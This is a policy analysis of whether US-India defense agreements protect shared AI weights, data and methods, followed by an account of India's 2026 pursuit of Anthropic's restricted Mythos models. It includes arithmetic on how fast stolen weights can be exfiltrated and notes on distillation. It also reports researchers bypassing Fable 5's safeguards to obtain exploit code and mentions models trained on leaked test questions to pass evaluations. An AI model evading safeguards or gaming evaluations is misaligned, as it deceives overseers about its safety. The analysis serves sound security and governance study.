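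There is less public evidence of BECA's use since then. In October 2024 India and China agreed on patrols at the remaining friction points in Ladakh, which reduced the need for urgent American help there. The MQ-9B drones that India agreed to lease in August 2026 could make good use of American digital charts, but the lease alone does not prove that India receives any under BECA.

A crisis with Pakistan would show more about how far India can rely on American data than a crisis with China would. The United States has good reason to help India watch China, but it stayed neutral in India's 2025 conflict with Pakistan.

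### The GPS story of 1999

Indian worries about dependence often go back to the Kargil conflict of 1999, when Pakistani forces occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. Indian newspapers have often repeated a story that India asked the United States for Global Positioning System (GPS) data and Washington refused. The story is now a standard argument for NavIC, the regional satellite navigation system India later built.

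The story is poorly sourced and usually appears without a named official, a date for the request or a document recording the reply. It is also unclear what India would have asked for, since GPS satellites broadcast continuously and anyone with a receiver can use the civilian signal without American permission. The request could have been for the more accurate military signal, which requires special receivers, or for maps of the area.

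A refusal would still have been believable, since India was under American sanctions at the time. Until May 2000, the United States also deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal worldwide, causing errors of up to about 100 meters. Indian planners therefore had a well-documented reason to distrust American navigation data, whether or not Washington refused a specific request.

BECA would not have solved the problem, because it covers map data, not satellite signals. An Indian missile using excellent American elevation data could still lose accuracy if its satellite signal failed.

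### What India could lose or reveal

India would depend on the United States more for some kinds of BECA data than for others. Either side can end the Latvian agreement on 180 days' notice, and both keep the data they have already received. Elevation data for a mountain range would remain useful to India for years after sharing stopped. Images of Chinese troops could be out of date within days, so losing access to new ones would hurt India much more if it had come to rely on them.

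Deliberately degraded data would be harder to notice than a cutoff. India could check American elevation data for Indian territory against its own surveys. It can't send surveyors into Tibet, but it could compare the data with images from its own and commercial satellites. India would be safest using American data to improve a map it could already make, and most exposed where it had no other source.

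India also has to consider what it gives away. Under its demanding terms, Latvia agreed to supply all the products of its armed forces' mapping service, lists of place names and an official description of its international boundaries. India would have had strong reasons to negotiate a shorter list, because it has long restricted detailed maps of its border areas and disputes parts of its borders with both China and Pakistan.

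American satellites can already photograph Indian terrain, so India would reveal little by sharing an ordinary map. Ground measurements would reveal more, because photographs cannot replace a detailed gravity survey. The gravity data that help India's missiles fly accurately could also help another country model their flight or aim its own missiles.

The rules offer some protection against disclosure. US law lets the Pentagon withhold map products from the public if it obtained them under an international agreement that restricts their release (text on Justia). The Latvian agreement also requires each side to take all lawful steps to prevent disclosure.

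Sharing with other governments is a bigger problem. If Latvia and the United States both take part in a military, humanitarian or peacekeeping operation, the NGA may give Latvian data to the other countries involved without asking Latvia again. India and Pakistan have both joined the Combined Maritime Forces, a US-led naval partnership. Under the Latvian wording, the NGA could give Indian charts to Pakistan for one of the partnership's operations. To prevent this, India would need to remove that clause or require its own consent each time, as it reportedly required for data under COMCASA.

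### Sharing the map, keeping the satellite

In January 2006 the NGA's director promised South Korea's army a digital terrain map of the Korean Peninsula, according to a Yonhap report on DefenceTalk. The United States had made the map with military satellites. South Korea would receive the map, but not the satellites or control over where they pointed.

This separation lets the NGA release data in graded amounts. It can give one partner a coarse map, another a finer one and a third an image of a single valley, all from the same collection system. It can also start with basic data and offer more as its confidence in the partner grows. Similarly, hosted access to an AI model gives users the model's answers while the provider keeps the weights.

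Withholding the system still leaves some risk, because a very sharp image can reveal how good the satellite's camera is, even if the place it shows is unimportant. American law therefore also lets the Pentagon keep a map product from the public if it would expose the capabilities used to make it. A provider that grades its releases has to judge both what the recipient could do with each product and what the product reveals about the system.

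## Which clauses would cover AI weights, data and research

India signed the last of the five agreements in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. Any protection they give AI comes from clauses that negotiators wrote for radar reports, radios, fuel and maps. How well those clauses cover AI depends on what the United States shares.

| What India receives | What theft or misuse looks like | Closest existing clause | How well it fits |
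|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Someone copies the file and runs the model elsewhere | GSOMIA's rules on clearances, storage, copies and onward transfer | Fairly well, but only for classified weights |
| Training data | Someone copies the dataset, tampers with it or trains an unapproved model on it | BECA's limits on commercial use and third-party transfer | Only for maps, imagery and related data |
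| Evaluation data | A developer trains a model on the test questions, so the model passes without having improved | GSOMIA's limit on new uses | Well, if the tests are classified |
| Research methods | An engineer explains a technique to another laboratory | GSOMIA's protection of spoken information and the ISA's clearances for company staff | Poorly, because few methods are classified and people remember them |
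| Hosted access | A user lends out an account, attacks a network with the model's help or trains a rival model on its answers | COMCASA's terms for equipment that stays in American ownership | Only by analogy |

GSOMIA appears most often because it covers secrets in general. LEMOA is absent because it offers little protection for what India receives.

### Why GSOMIA would not cover a company's model

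GSOMIA protects classified military information, and an ordinary commercial model is not classified. Under President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526, officials can classify information only if the US government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. A company that builds a model with its own money and staff owns the weights. It could sell them to an Indian firm without triggering GSOMIA or the ISA, even if the weights would be dangerous in the hands of a thief.

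The Pentagon could create a model that GSOMIA does cover, for example by paying a company to train an existing model further on classified intelligence reports. AI models can memorize and repeat passages from their training material, so officials would have good reason to mark the new weights Secret. If the Pentagon gave India's Ministry of Defence a copy, GSOMIA's rules on storage, clearances and onward transfer would apply. If an American contractor sent the weights to a private Indian firm, the ISA's rules on company sites and staff would apply too.

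Even then, one of the usual clauses would be too loose for weights. The Japanese agreements that are the best guide to GSOMIA's details let the recipient government release information to a domestic contractor without asking the provider again. That is reasonable for a drawing of one radar part, but every contractor that received weights would have the whole model.

The two governments could also agree to treat some unclassified company material as if it were classified, much as Japan protects Indian Restricted information one level higher. This might suit a defense laboratory, which already has cleared staff and guarded buildings, but it would be excessive for an Indian bank that wants to improve its chatbot.

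### A different law and a different department

Civilian export controls, which Congress assigned to the Commerce Department, do cover technology that companies own. Commerce lists the controlled items, issues the licenses and is solely responsible for enforcement, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO) explained in 2026. The Pentagon, which runs the foundational agreements, can't promise India a Commerce license, and India's signature on GSOMIA doesn't exempt an American company from needing one.

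In its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which contained the first American export controls on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe. The controls applied to unpublished models that took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) required developers to get a license to send such weights to any country. Officials would start from a presumption of refusal if the user was headquartered outside the United States and 18 listed partners, which did not include India.

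India had signed all five agreements by then, but they did not give it easier access to weights. The rule let a government raise its country's allowance of AI chips by giving Washington formal assurances, but it had no similar provision for weights.

The rule was stricter about who controlled a copy of the weights than about where it was kept. An American cloud company could have kept the weights in its own data center in India, without applying for an individual license, if the site met certain security conditions. COMCASA probably works similarly, with the United States keeping ownership of encrypted radios that Indian crews use.

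On May 13, 2025, two days before the main compliance date for the AI Diffusion Rule, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The legal position then stayed unclear for 18 months. Morrison Foerster told clients in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* that Commerce had not specifically addressed the controls on weights. According to Pillsbury, another law firm, the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations when GAO examined the matter a year later.

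Commerce finally removed the entry for weights on November 19, 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains. The replacement rule requires a license to send advanced American chips to a data center if the sender knows that the data center will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. This applies wherever the data center is, so it could affect one in India with Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop such companies from using American chips remotely to train advanced models.

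American law therefore no longer has a standing export control written specifically for weights, but this does not guarantee India access to them, or even hosted access. In June 2026, while the old rule was still formally in effect but unenforced, Commerce told Anthropic by letter that it needed a license to export two of its models to any foreign person (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Commerce lifted the restriction on June 30 (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

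The letter also departed from the approach of the 2025 rule, whose conditions expressly allowed approved data centers to let customers use AI models over a network. If using a hosted model counts as an export, Commerce can cut off Indian users even though the weights never leave the United States. Otherwise, it would need some other legal power to do so.

A new control on weights could also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections in case they do.

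### Why a compute threshold could miss capable models

An AI agreement with India would have to define which models it covers. The threshold in the old 2025 rule, 10²⁶ training operations, would be a poor way to do this because a developer with efficient training methods might build one of the most capable models with fewer operations. The rule would have left that model's weights uncontrolled.

The rule also had an exemption that could only raise the threshold. It did not control a model trained with fewer operations than developers would need to match the best model with published weights. The exemption was sensible, since controlling a model is of little use when anyone can download an equally good one. But if training methods keep improving, a threshold that stays fixed or rises could miss increasingly capable models.

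The two governments could instead list models by name, as Commerce did in its June letter, or define them by what they can do in tests. A list is clear but needs an update with every release. Tests would keep up better, though the governments would have to agree on them and keep the questions secret.

### How quickly a model can leave

If a model has one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and each takes up one byte, the file is one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A connection that carries 10 billion bits per second could send the whole file, which is eight trillion bits, in 800 seconds.

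| Connection speed | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 0.5 megabits per second | 185 days |

A thief in a hurry could first compress each parameter to half a byte, usually with some loss of quality, and halve these times.

GSOMIA-type rules require the recipient to report a loss immediately. A prompt warning is useful when the provider can still change its plans or replace its encryption keys, and a stolen image of troop positions may be out of date within days. Nobody can recall copied weights or change them remotely, so even a warning within the hour would not undo the theft.

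Stolen weights lose some of their value as developers release better models, but their capabilities stay the same. A stolen model that was good at finding software flaws can still find them in any system whose owners haven't fixed them.

Protection therefore has to work before the copying finishes. The U.S. Department of Commerce's 2025 rule required data centers to keep controlled weights on dedicated machines, work out how much data each connection to those machines legitimately needed to send, and limit the connection to that amount. If a connection could still send out the whole model within six months, users could reach the weights only through a narrow interface that the operator had secured against extraction. For the one-terabyte model, that threshold is about half a megabit per second, less than many video calls use.

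None of the foundational agreements is known to contain anything like this. The closest clause in the Japanese agreements lets the recipient make only as many copies as official purposes require. That clause would make unauthorized copying a breach but would not slow it down.

Speed limits also don't stop someone from carrying the model out on a drive. The 2025 rule addressed this through staff vetting, protection against tampering, and either guard patrols or intrusion sensors with a 15-minute response time. That response time is slightly longer than it takes to transfer the model over the fastest connection in the table.

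### How much security is enough?

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues gave officials a vocabulary for this question in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from RAND, an American research organization. They defined five security levels by the kind of attacker a developer could probably stop:

1. amateurs;
2. professional criminals looking for easy targets;
3. organized cybercrime groups and insiders;
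4. routine operations by leading state hacking agencies;
5. the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

The report also identified 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights and estimated which attackers could carry out each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets requirements for the highest security level, at which a data center could plausibly withstand a top-priority attack by a state whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. The standard is in its first revision, so no data center can have a long record of meeting it.

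Outsiders know little about which level American developers have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though increasingly they would keep them only in data centers. A developer that keeps weights on researchers' machines has many more places to defend.

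This uncertainty exposes a weakness in the Arms Export Control Act, which requires the recipient to give substantially the same protection as the United States does. That requirement works only when the American standard is high. If an American developer were only at level 3 and India matched it, India would comply, but a Chinese state agency could still probably break into either site. An AI agreement should therefore set a fixed security level that both countries have to meet.

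Keeping the weights at a second site adds risk even if it is as secure as the first. If each site had an independent 5 percent chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one losing them would be 9.75 percent. The real figures are unknown, but the United States would accept extra risk even if it trusted India completely.

Clearances and guards protect a government's secrets from other people, so even a high security level would not stop the Indian government from copying weights it lawfully held. If Washington's main worry is what a future Indian government might do, hosted access is much safer.

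### Data for training and data for testing

BECA covers a type of training data that military AI developers want. For example, the NGA might give India satellite images with every armored vehicle labeled, which Indian engineers could use to train a model to find such vehicles. BECA's usual terms would stop India from selling the images or passing them to another country. It is much less clear whether they would stop India from selling the model. Its weights may not contain any recognizable images, even though they depend on labels that American analysts spent years producing.

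If India then exported the model, Washington might call it a third-party transfer, and New Delhi would probably call it the sale of an Indian product. Both arguments are reasonable because the terms were meant for copies of maps. The 2025 rule was clearer about weights, because a controlled model stayed controlled after someone abroad had trained it further or compressed it. India would find the same rule for data much harder to accept, since a small share of American images could give Washington a veto over an otherwise Indian model. The two sides would do better to settle this in the separate arrangement for each dataset.

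Someone with access to the labeled images could also tamper with them, changing a few hundred so that the finished model overlooked one type of vehicle. Secrecy rules do not address this, because the culprit reveals nothing. India would need a way to check that its training data matched what the NGA had sent, and each side would need a record of every later change.

Evaluation data fit the existing rules better. These are the questions and tasks that developers and governments use to find out what a model can do, including whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. If the questions leak, a developer can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test then overstates the model's ability or safety. Questions about weapons may also be dangerous to publish.

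The US government could write many such tests itself, and it could classify those that draw on weapons secrets. GSOMIA would then cover them with little adjustment. Only cleared people with a need to know could see the questions, and India could not use them for a new purpose, such as training, without American approval. If the questions leaked, the government could repair the damage by writing new ones, though this would take longer than changing an encryption key. The loss of weights could not be repaired this way.

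### Methods that people carry in their heads

A research method can be as valuable as a model and is far easier to share. A developer might need months and a great deal of computing power to discover that one order of training tasks works better than another, but an engineer could pass on the result in a sentence.

A later RAND report extends the work on weights to "algorithmic insights". RAND notes that a developer can gather its weights in one place and guard them, but its insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people. The report sets out five security levels for insights, matched to five kinds of attacker, as a way to assess protection rather than a set of rules.

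GSOMIA covers spoken information, so an Indian officer could not lawfully repeat a classified method learned in a meeting. But most valuable AI methods are unclassified trade secrets, which GSOMIA does not protect. If an Indian engineer left an American laboratory for one in Bengaluru, the old employer would have to rely on a confidentiality contract and trade secret law to protect its methods, probably in an Indian court.

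Export controls would not have closed this gap either. Under American rules, giving a foreign citizen controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. The 2025 rule made an exception for permanent employees of companies headquartered in the United States or the listed partner countries. An Indian citizen on the permanent staff of an American laboratory could therefore have worked with controlled weights in the United States without a license. Without the exception, laboratories would have had to get licenses for many of their own researchers or exclude them.

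Leaks of methods are also hard to prove. A copied file of weights can be identified because it contains the same trillion numbers as the original, but a laboratory that uses the same technique as another may have read about it, worked it out independently or hired someone who knew it. A broad ban on passing on American methods would lead to accusations that neither government could settle.

A narrower rule is more practical for a joint project. Before work starts, the two sides could list the methods that American staff may discuss, much as BECA's arrangements probably list the exact datasets to share. Both sides would then know what American staff could and could not share. Anything an Indian researcher worked out alone would belong to India.

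### Copying a model by using it

Hosted access keeps the weights away from users but lets them collect the model's answers. Someone who collects enough answers can train another model to imitate them, a process called distillation. The new model has different weights but reproduces some of the original's abilities. Distillation doesn't require breaking into anything, but it is usually less damaging than the theft of weights because the copier still needs a reasonably good model to start from and chips to train it on.

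Limits on connection speed can't prevent someone from using a hosted model's answers to train a smaller one. Suppose 10,000 Indian officials each receive 5,000 words of answers a day from a hosted American model. That is 50 million words a day, or about 300 megabytes of text. Sending out one terabyte at that rate would take more than nine years, so the connection would easily pass the 2025 rule's six-month test. But the officials would still receive about 18 billion words in a year, far more than an engineer would need to train a smaller model in a particular skill.

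GSOMIA's limit on new uses is the closest existing rule. If the United States provided a model to help plan disaster relief, training a competing model on its answers would be a new purpose and would need approval. But GSOMIA would apply only if the answers were classified. For an ordinary account, the developer would have to rely on its terms of service and could do little more than close the account.

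The developer could look for signs of distillation, such as thousands of similar questions arriving in a systematic order. To do that well, it has to read what users type. An Indian army planner's questions might reveal where a unit is going or what equipment it lacks, so India would want the developer to read as little as possible, even though that would weaken the protection against distillation.

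India could keep the logs itself, search them for signs of copying and report what it found. This would protect its secrets but repeat a weakness of the GSOMIA-type rules, under which the country responsible for a loss also investigates it. A better compromise might be to search the logs with software that both governments had examined and pass only suspicious cases to a joint team. Neither side would be fully satisfied, because the software could miss a patient copier who spread the questions across many accounts, and it would still flag some innocent but sensitive questions.

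The foundational agreements would only partly protect what India types into an AI system. GSOMIA protects classified information that India gives to the US government. If the information went to an American company's computers, the ISA might apply, but the company would need cleared staff and an approved site, which an ordinary commercial service would normally lack. India reported that under COMCASA nobody may pass on its data without its consent, and that promise would be a better model. An AI version should also stop the developer from training on India's questions.

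### What an AI annex would have to add

The two governments could add an AI annex to GSOMIA, just as they added one for private industry in 2019. They would also have to widen GSOMIA's scope, so a separate agreement might be simpler. In either case, the Commerce Department would have to take part, because a promise from the Pentagon alone would not settle export licensing.

The annex would need provisions on at least these points:

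- **Coverage.** It should list the models, datasets and methods it protects, including unclassified ones that companies own, and say who can change the list.
- **Licenses.** Commerce should state how it will treat an export that meets the annex's terms, and whether hosted access needs a license at all.
- **Security.** Both countries should meet a fixed level, with limits on copies and connection speeds. An outside assessor should check each site every year, as the 2025 rule would have required.
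- **Later models.** The text should cover models that India trains from American weights, data or answers, and specify which of them India can sell.
- **Incidents.** The holder should report a suspected theft within hours, preserve the logs and let the owner's experts join the investigation.
- **Indian data.** The developer should not keep, share or train on Indian questions without consent.
- **Supply.** India should have a minimum notice period before the United States withdraws a model, with exceptions that both sides have defined in advance.
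- **Ending.** The holder should delete any weights when the agreement expires.

Some of these clauses would be easy to write, but compliance would be hard to check. India could delete one copy of the weights in front of an American official and keep another. Yearly assessments would also revive the old dispute over inspectors on Indian bases. A commercial data center would be less sensitive than a base, so India might accept outside assessors there, especially if they were Indian specialists approved by both governments.

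Supply would probably be the hardest point to agree on. India would want a promise strong enough to survive a crisis, while American officials would want the power to stop supply immediately if they discovered a theft or a dangerous use. A long notice period with an exception for "national security" would give India little assurance. The exceptions would have to be much narrower, covering cases such as a confirmed breach at a particular site, and affect only that site.

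The developer could solve some of this by sending encrypted weights to sealed machines in India that unlock them only inside the chip, and supplying a new key every few months. Indian users would get fast local service, and their questions could stay in the country. The developer could end the service by withholding the next key, which would make the weights a little more like a COMCASA radio.

The arrangement works only if the seal holds. Indian specialists, or a foreign agency that got into the building, would have physical possession of the machines and plenty of time to attack them. Once someone had extracted the weights, changing the key would achieve nothing. New Delhi would also recognize the key as the kind of off switch it tried to rule out in COMCASA, and would presumably ask for several years of keys in advance.

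Evaluation data would be easier to start with. The files are small, governments can write many of the tests themselves, GSOMIA already suits the classified ones, and the damage from a leak would not be permanent. Each government would also learn how well the other protects AI material before having to trust it with a model. But India might well refuse to negotiate about tests alone, because it wants access to the models.

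## How India obtained restricted American AI models in 2026

On April 7, 2026, the American company Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model with advanced cybersecurity skills, according to TechRepublic's *India's Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits*. Anthropic thought the model too risky for general release because attackers, as well as defenders, could use it to find software flaws. India's government wanted to use it to protect Indian networks. Its efforts to get the model, which lasted until November, show how the two countries share sensitive AI in practice.

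### A few places in Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing serious software flaws before attackers exploit them. The program started with about 50 partners, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026).

In May, Indian officials reportedly went beyond seeking a place in the program and asked Anthropic to host its models on computers inside India. They were worried about national security, data protection and which country's law would apply to sensitive information on foreign servers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos triggers call for sovereign AI infrastructure in India* (2026), which relays a report by Moneycontrol. Anthropic is not known to have agreed.

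In early June Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Glasswing, fewer than ten of them Indian. The Indian participants included government bodies and private organizations, but neither they nor Anthropic disclosed their names. Anthropic was looking for organizations where a cyberattack could spread across borders and affect more than 100 million people. India's finance and IT ministers had held meetings about Mythos. But the government would not represent private companies that wanted access, according to *India secures early access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors*. An Indian bank presumably had to persuade Anthropic on its own.

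Organizations from 13 other countries also had access under the expansion. Most of those countries are American allies, but Switzerland is neutral, so access evidently did not require an alliance with the United States.

### The June cut-off

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few Glasswing partners could use it.

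Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says its other models were unaffected. The Indian organizations in Glasswing therefore probably kept access to Mythos Preview, and India's immediate loss was small.

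Researchers at Amazon had prompted the order by finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later tested less capable models and found they could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the government withdrew a model worldwide over an ability that was already widely available.

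Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell one company confidentially that it now needs a license for a specific export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two powers that Commerce cited. The first is a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, although the order applied to foreigners from every country and so restricted an Indian hospital as much as a Chinese intelligence agency. The second is a statutory power to place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

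The essay also argues that using a hosted model may not count as an export. Under the rules Commerce relied on for foreigners inside the United States, a company exports technology only if it "releases" it to them, and someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or code. Commerce could reply that distillation lets users copy some of a model's abilities. But under the same rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

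The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23. Even if the legal objections are correct, they would be little help to a foreign government that lost access in a similar way. Anthropic obeyed the order the day it arrived, and Commerce lifted it after 18 days, much sooner than most courts could decide such a case.

Access returned in stages. On June 26, Commerce allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to listed "trusted partners" and their foreign employees (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic described these partners as US organizations. An Indian engineer working for one of them could therefore use Mythos 5 before India's cybersecurity agency could.

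On June 30 the Commerce Department dropped the license requirement for both versions, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The company also promised US officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that officials could test them before a broad release.

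Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government about expanding Mythos 5 access to its other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, so Washington kept some influence over who received the model after lifting the formal restriction. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

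### What Washington told India

S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in India's IT ministry, was in Washington for a summit while the restrictions were in force. He asked American officials how the United States could be a reliable source of AI because, he told ANI, "we can't have abrupt cutoffs" in something India was going to use (*India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability*, 2026).

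Krishnan told Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI 'kill switch'*, that the United States had replied that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off". He told ANI that the United States had said it would ensure access was not a problem "for trusted partners".

The promise Seth reported would protect access India already had but would not oblige Washington to approve anything new. The one ANI reported sounds broader, but it depends on who counts as trusted. The Commerce letter of June 26 used the same phrase for specific listed organizations, so India could be a trusted country in diplomatic talks while most Indian organizations still had no access.

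Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told ANI in *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026) that the discussions were too sensitive to describe and that the United States intended a "gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models. He did not publicly repeat the promise that Krishnan reported.

Neither government has published a text of the assurance. Indian officials are also the main source for COMCASA's promise of no disruption, but that promise came with a signed ten-year agreement. The AI assurance has no known duration, exceptions or penalty.

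Krishnan also told Seth that American officials were considering reviewing models before their release. That suggests a possible bargain in which Washington would be strict about what it approved but would not later withdraw access. The June events show why Washington would find this hard to accept. Anthropic, the US government and outside testers had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, yet officials still received the report that alarmed them after it. If Washington promised never to cut off approved access, it would give up the power it had just used.

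### CERT-In's wait

India also pursued alternatives alongside the assurance. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the IT ministry had started testing critical software with other advanced models and was speeding up work on Indian ones. Government sources told ANI that they supported Indian models to achieve strategic autonomy in technology.

The testing took place at the national cybersecurity agency, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In). On July 13 Krishnan said the agency had set up a "war room" where staff used substitute models to find and fix flaws. He called this a dry run for Mythos and estimated that the substitutes had 60 to 70 percent of its capabilities, according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026).

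The estimate is difficult to interpret because Krishnan did not explain how officials had measured it. A substitute could find two-thirds of the flaws that Mythos finds and still miss the most dangerous ones. He also did not name the substitutes, and if American companies hosted them, Washington could cut off India's access to these backups too.

Krishnan said that India was still negotiating the formal process for access to Mythos with US authorities and the companies, and that export controls were still a hurdle. The Commerce Department had dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 two weeks earlier, so he may have meant the approvals that Anthropic was still coordinating with Washington, or the threat of new controls. His account also suggests that CERT-In was not among the government bodies reported to have joined Glasswing in June.

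CERT-In had access by November 3, when IT ministry sources told PTI, an Indian news agency, that it would begin experimenting with Mythos. They did not specify which version. They said CERT-In would route tests to the model slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". According to a summary above the PTI story in Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026), a senior official said CERT-In was using limited datasets in an isolated environment. The story itself does not include this detail.

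If CERT-In submitted the control software for a power grid to a hosted model, Anthropic's computers would receive both the code and a list of its weaknesses. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate misuse. If it has a similar rule for Mythos, it could hold a record of unrepaired flaws in Indian infrastructure for a month. India would reveal less if it first tested a small program on a separate network.

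"Isolated environment" probably refers to CERT-In's testing setup, not a copy of Mythos in India. There is no public report that Anthropic gave India the weights.

CERT-In waited almost seven months for access after Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview. That was much shorter than the twelve years India took to sign LEMOA, the logistics agreement, but long for AI, since Anthropic had replaced Mythos Preview with a stronger model after two months.

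### The civilian channel

None of these accounts of the restrictions or India's access mentions a defense agreement. The officials they describe worked mainly for the US Commerce and State departments and India's IT ministry, which already had other forums for discussing technology.

One of these is TRUST (Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology), which President Trump and Prime Minister Modi launched in February 2025. It brings together governments, companies and universities from both countries to work on AI, semiconductors and other technologies. Helberg said he had discussed TRUST with the Indian delegation in June, according to India Gazette's *Excited to partner India*, but he did not say it had produced a decision on Mythos.

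The summit Krishnan attended was a meeting of Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains that India joined in February 2026. The group works on minerals processing, chip manufacturing, computing, transport, energy and data centers, according to Hindustan Times' *US Under Secretary Helberg to visit India to advance Pax Silica* (2026). At the summit, Helberg announced a manufacturing course with Stanford University and $50 million for PaxPass, a system for moving AI-related goods through Panama faster. These could help India make or ship hardware, but they don't give it access to a model.

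On November 15, India signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, a Pax Silica document, with the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*).

The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026) gives the fullest account of the State Department's announcement. The signatories agreed to work together to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies include software, knowledge, components and manufacturing capabilities whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile country a military or intelligence advantage. Unlike GSOMIA's definition, this one is broad enough to cover a company's model weights even if they are unclassified.

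The declaration does much less to settle how the countries will protect these things. It sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The groups will deal with the following subjects, according to 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026), an AI-generated item on a Chinese financial news site:

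- policies that encourage innovation;
- the use of AI in important industries;
- supply chain cooperation;
- a supply chain security center;
- technology security and resilience.

The technology security group would be a natural place to agree on safeguards for AI models, but the declaration's reported terms currently contain no security standard for weights, no procedure for requesting a model and no right to use one. India has agreed to help protect sensitive technology without an American commitment to supply any. Funding and enforcement are also uncertain. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still described the financing and monitoring of the signatories' commitments as open questions in December.

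Helberg planned to visit India from December 5 to 7 to discuss AI, semiconductors and critical minerals, according to Free Press Journal's *US Under Secretary Jacob Helberg To Visit India December 5-7* (2026). He reached New Delhi on December 6, and neither government had announced a result on AI by that evening. The two countries were also trying to finish a trade deal. Without one, Indian exports could face American tariffs of up to 25 percent, compared with 17 percent under a deal, according to Prokerala's *Top US economic diplomat Helberg in New Delhi* (2026). Both governments may have to divide their attention between AI access and tariffs.

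### Continuity or control

India's demand for continued access conflicts with the American wish to be able to withdraw a dangerous model. How far each side can get what it wants depends on where the model's weights are stored and who controls them.

| Arrangement | Could India keep using the model if Washington objected? | Could the United States withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer hosts the model in the United States | No | Yes, within hours |
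| Developer hosts the model in India | Only if India took over the machines and could make the model run | Yes, while the developer controls the machines |
| India holds the weights | Yes, if it has enough chips | No, but it could refuse newer versions |

The local hosting that India requested in May would have helped with data protection and legal jurisdiction, but it would not have prevented the June cut-off. Commerce's order applied to foreign users of the model, so Anthropic would have had to block them even on a server in Mumbai. India could try to seize the machines, but then no American company would want to put its best model there again.

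Holding the weights would give India much better continuity, but its copy would not improve by itself. If India had received Mythos Preview in April and nothing afterward, Anthropic would have had a newer model within about two months. An older model might be fine for translating government forms, but it would be a serious disadvantage in cybersecurity if attackers had a better one.

The strongest American argument for hosted access is that weights held in India would also be harder to make safe after a new danger appeared. Anthropic could apply the new filter it built in June to every Fable 5 request. If India held the weights, Anthropic would have to send the filter to India and trust Indian engineers to install it, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model without it.

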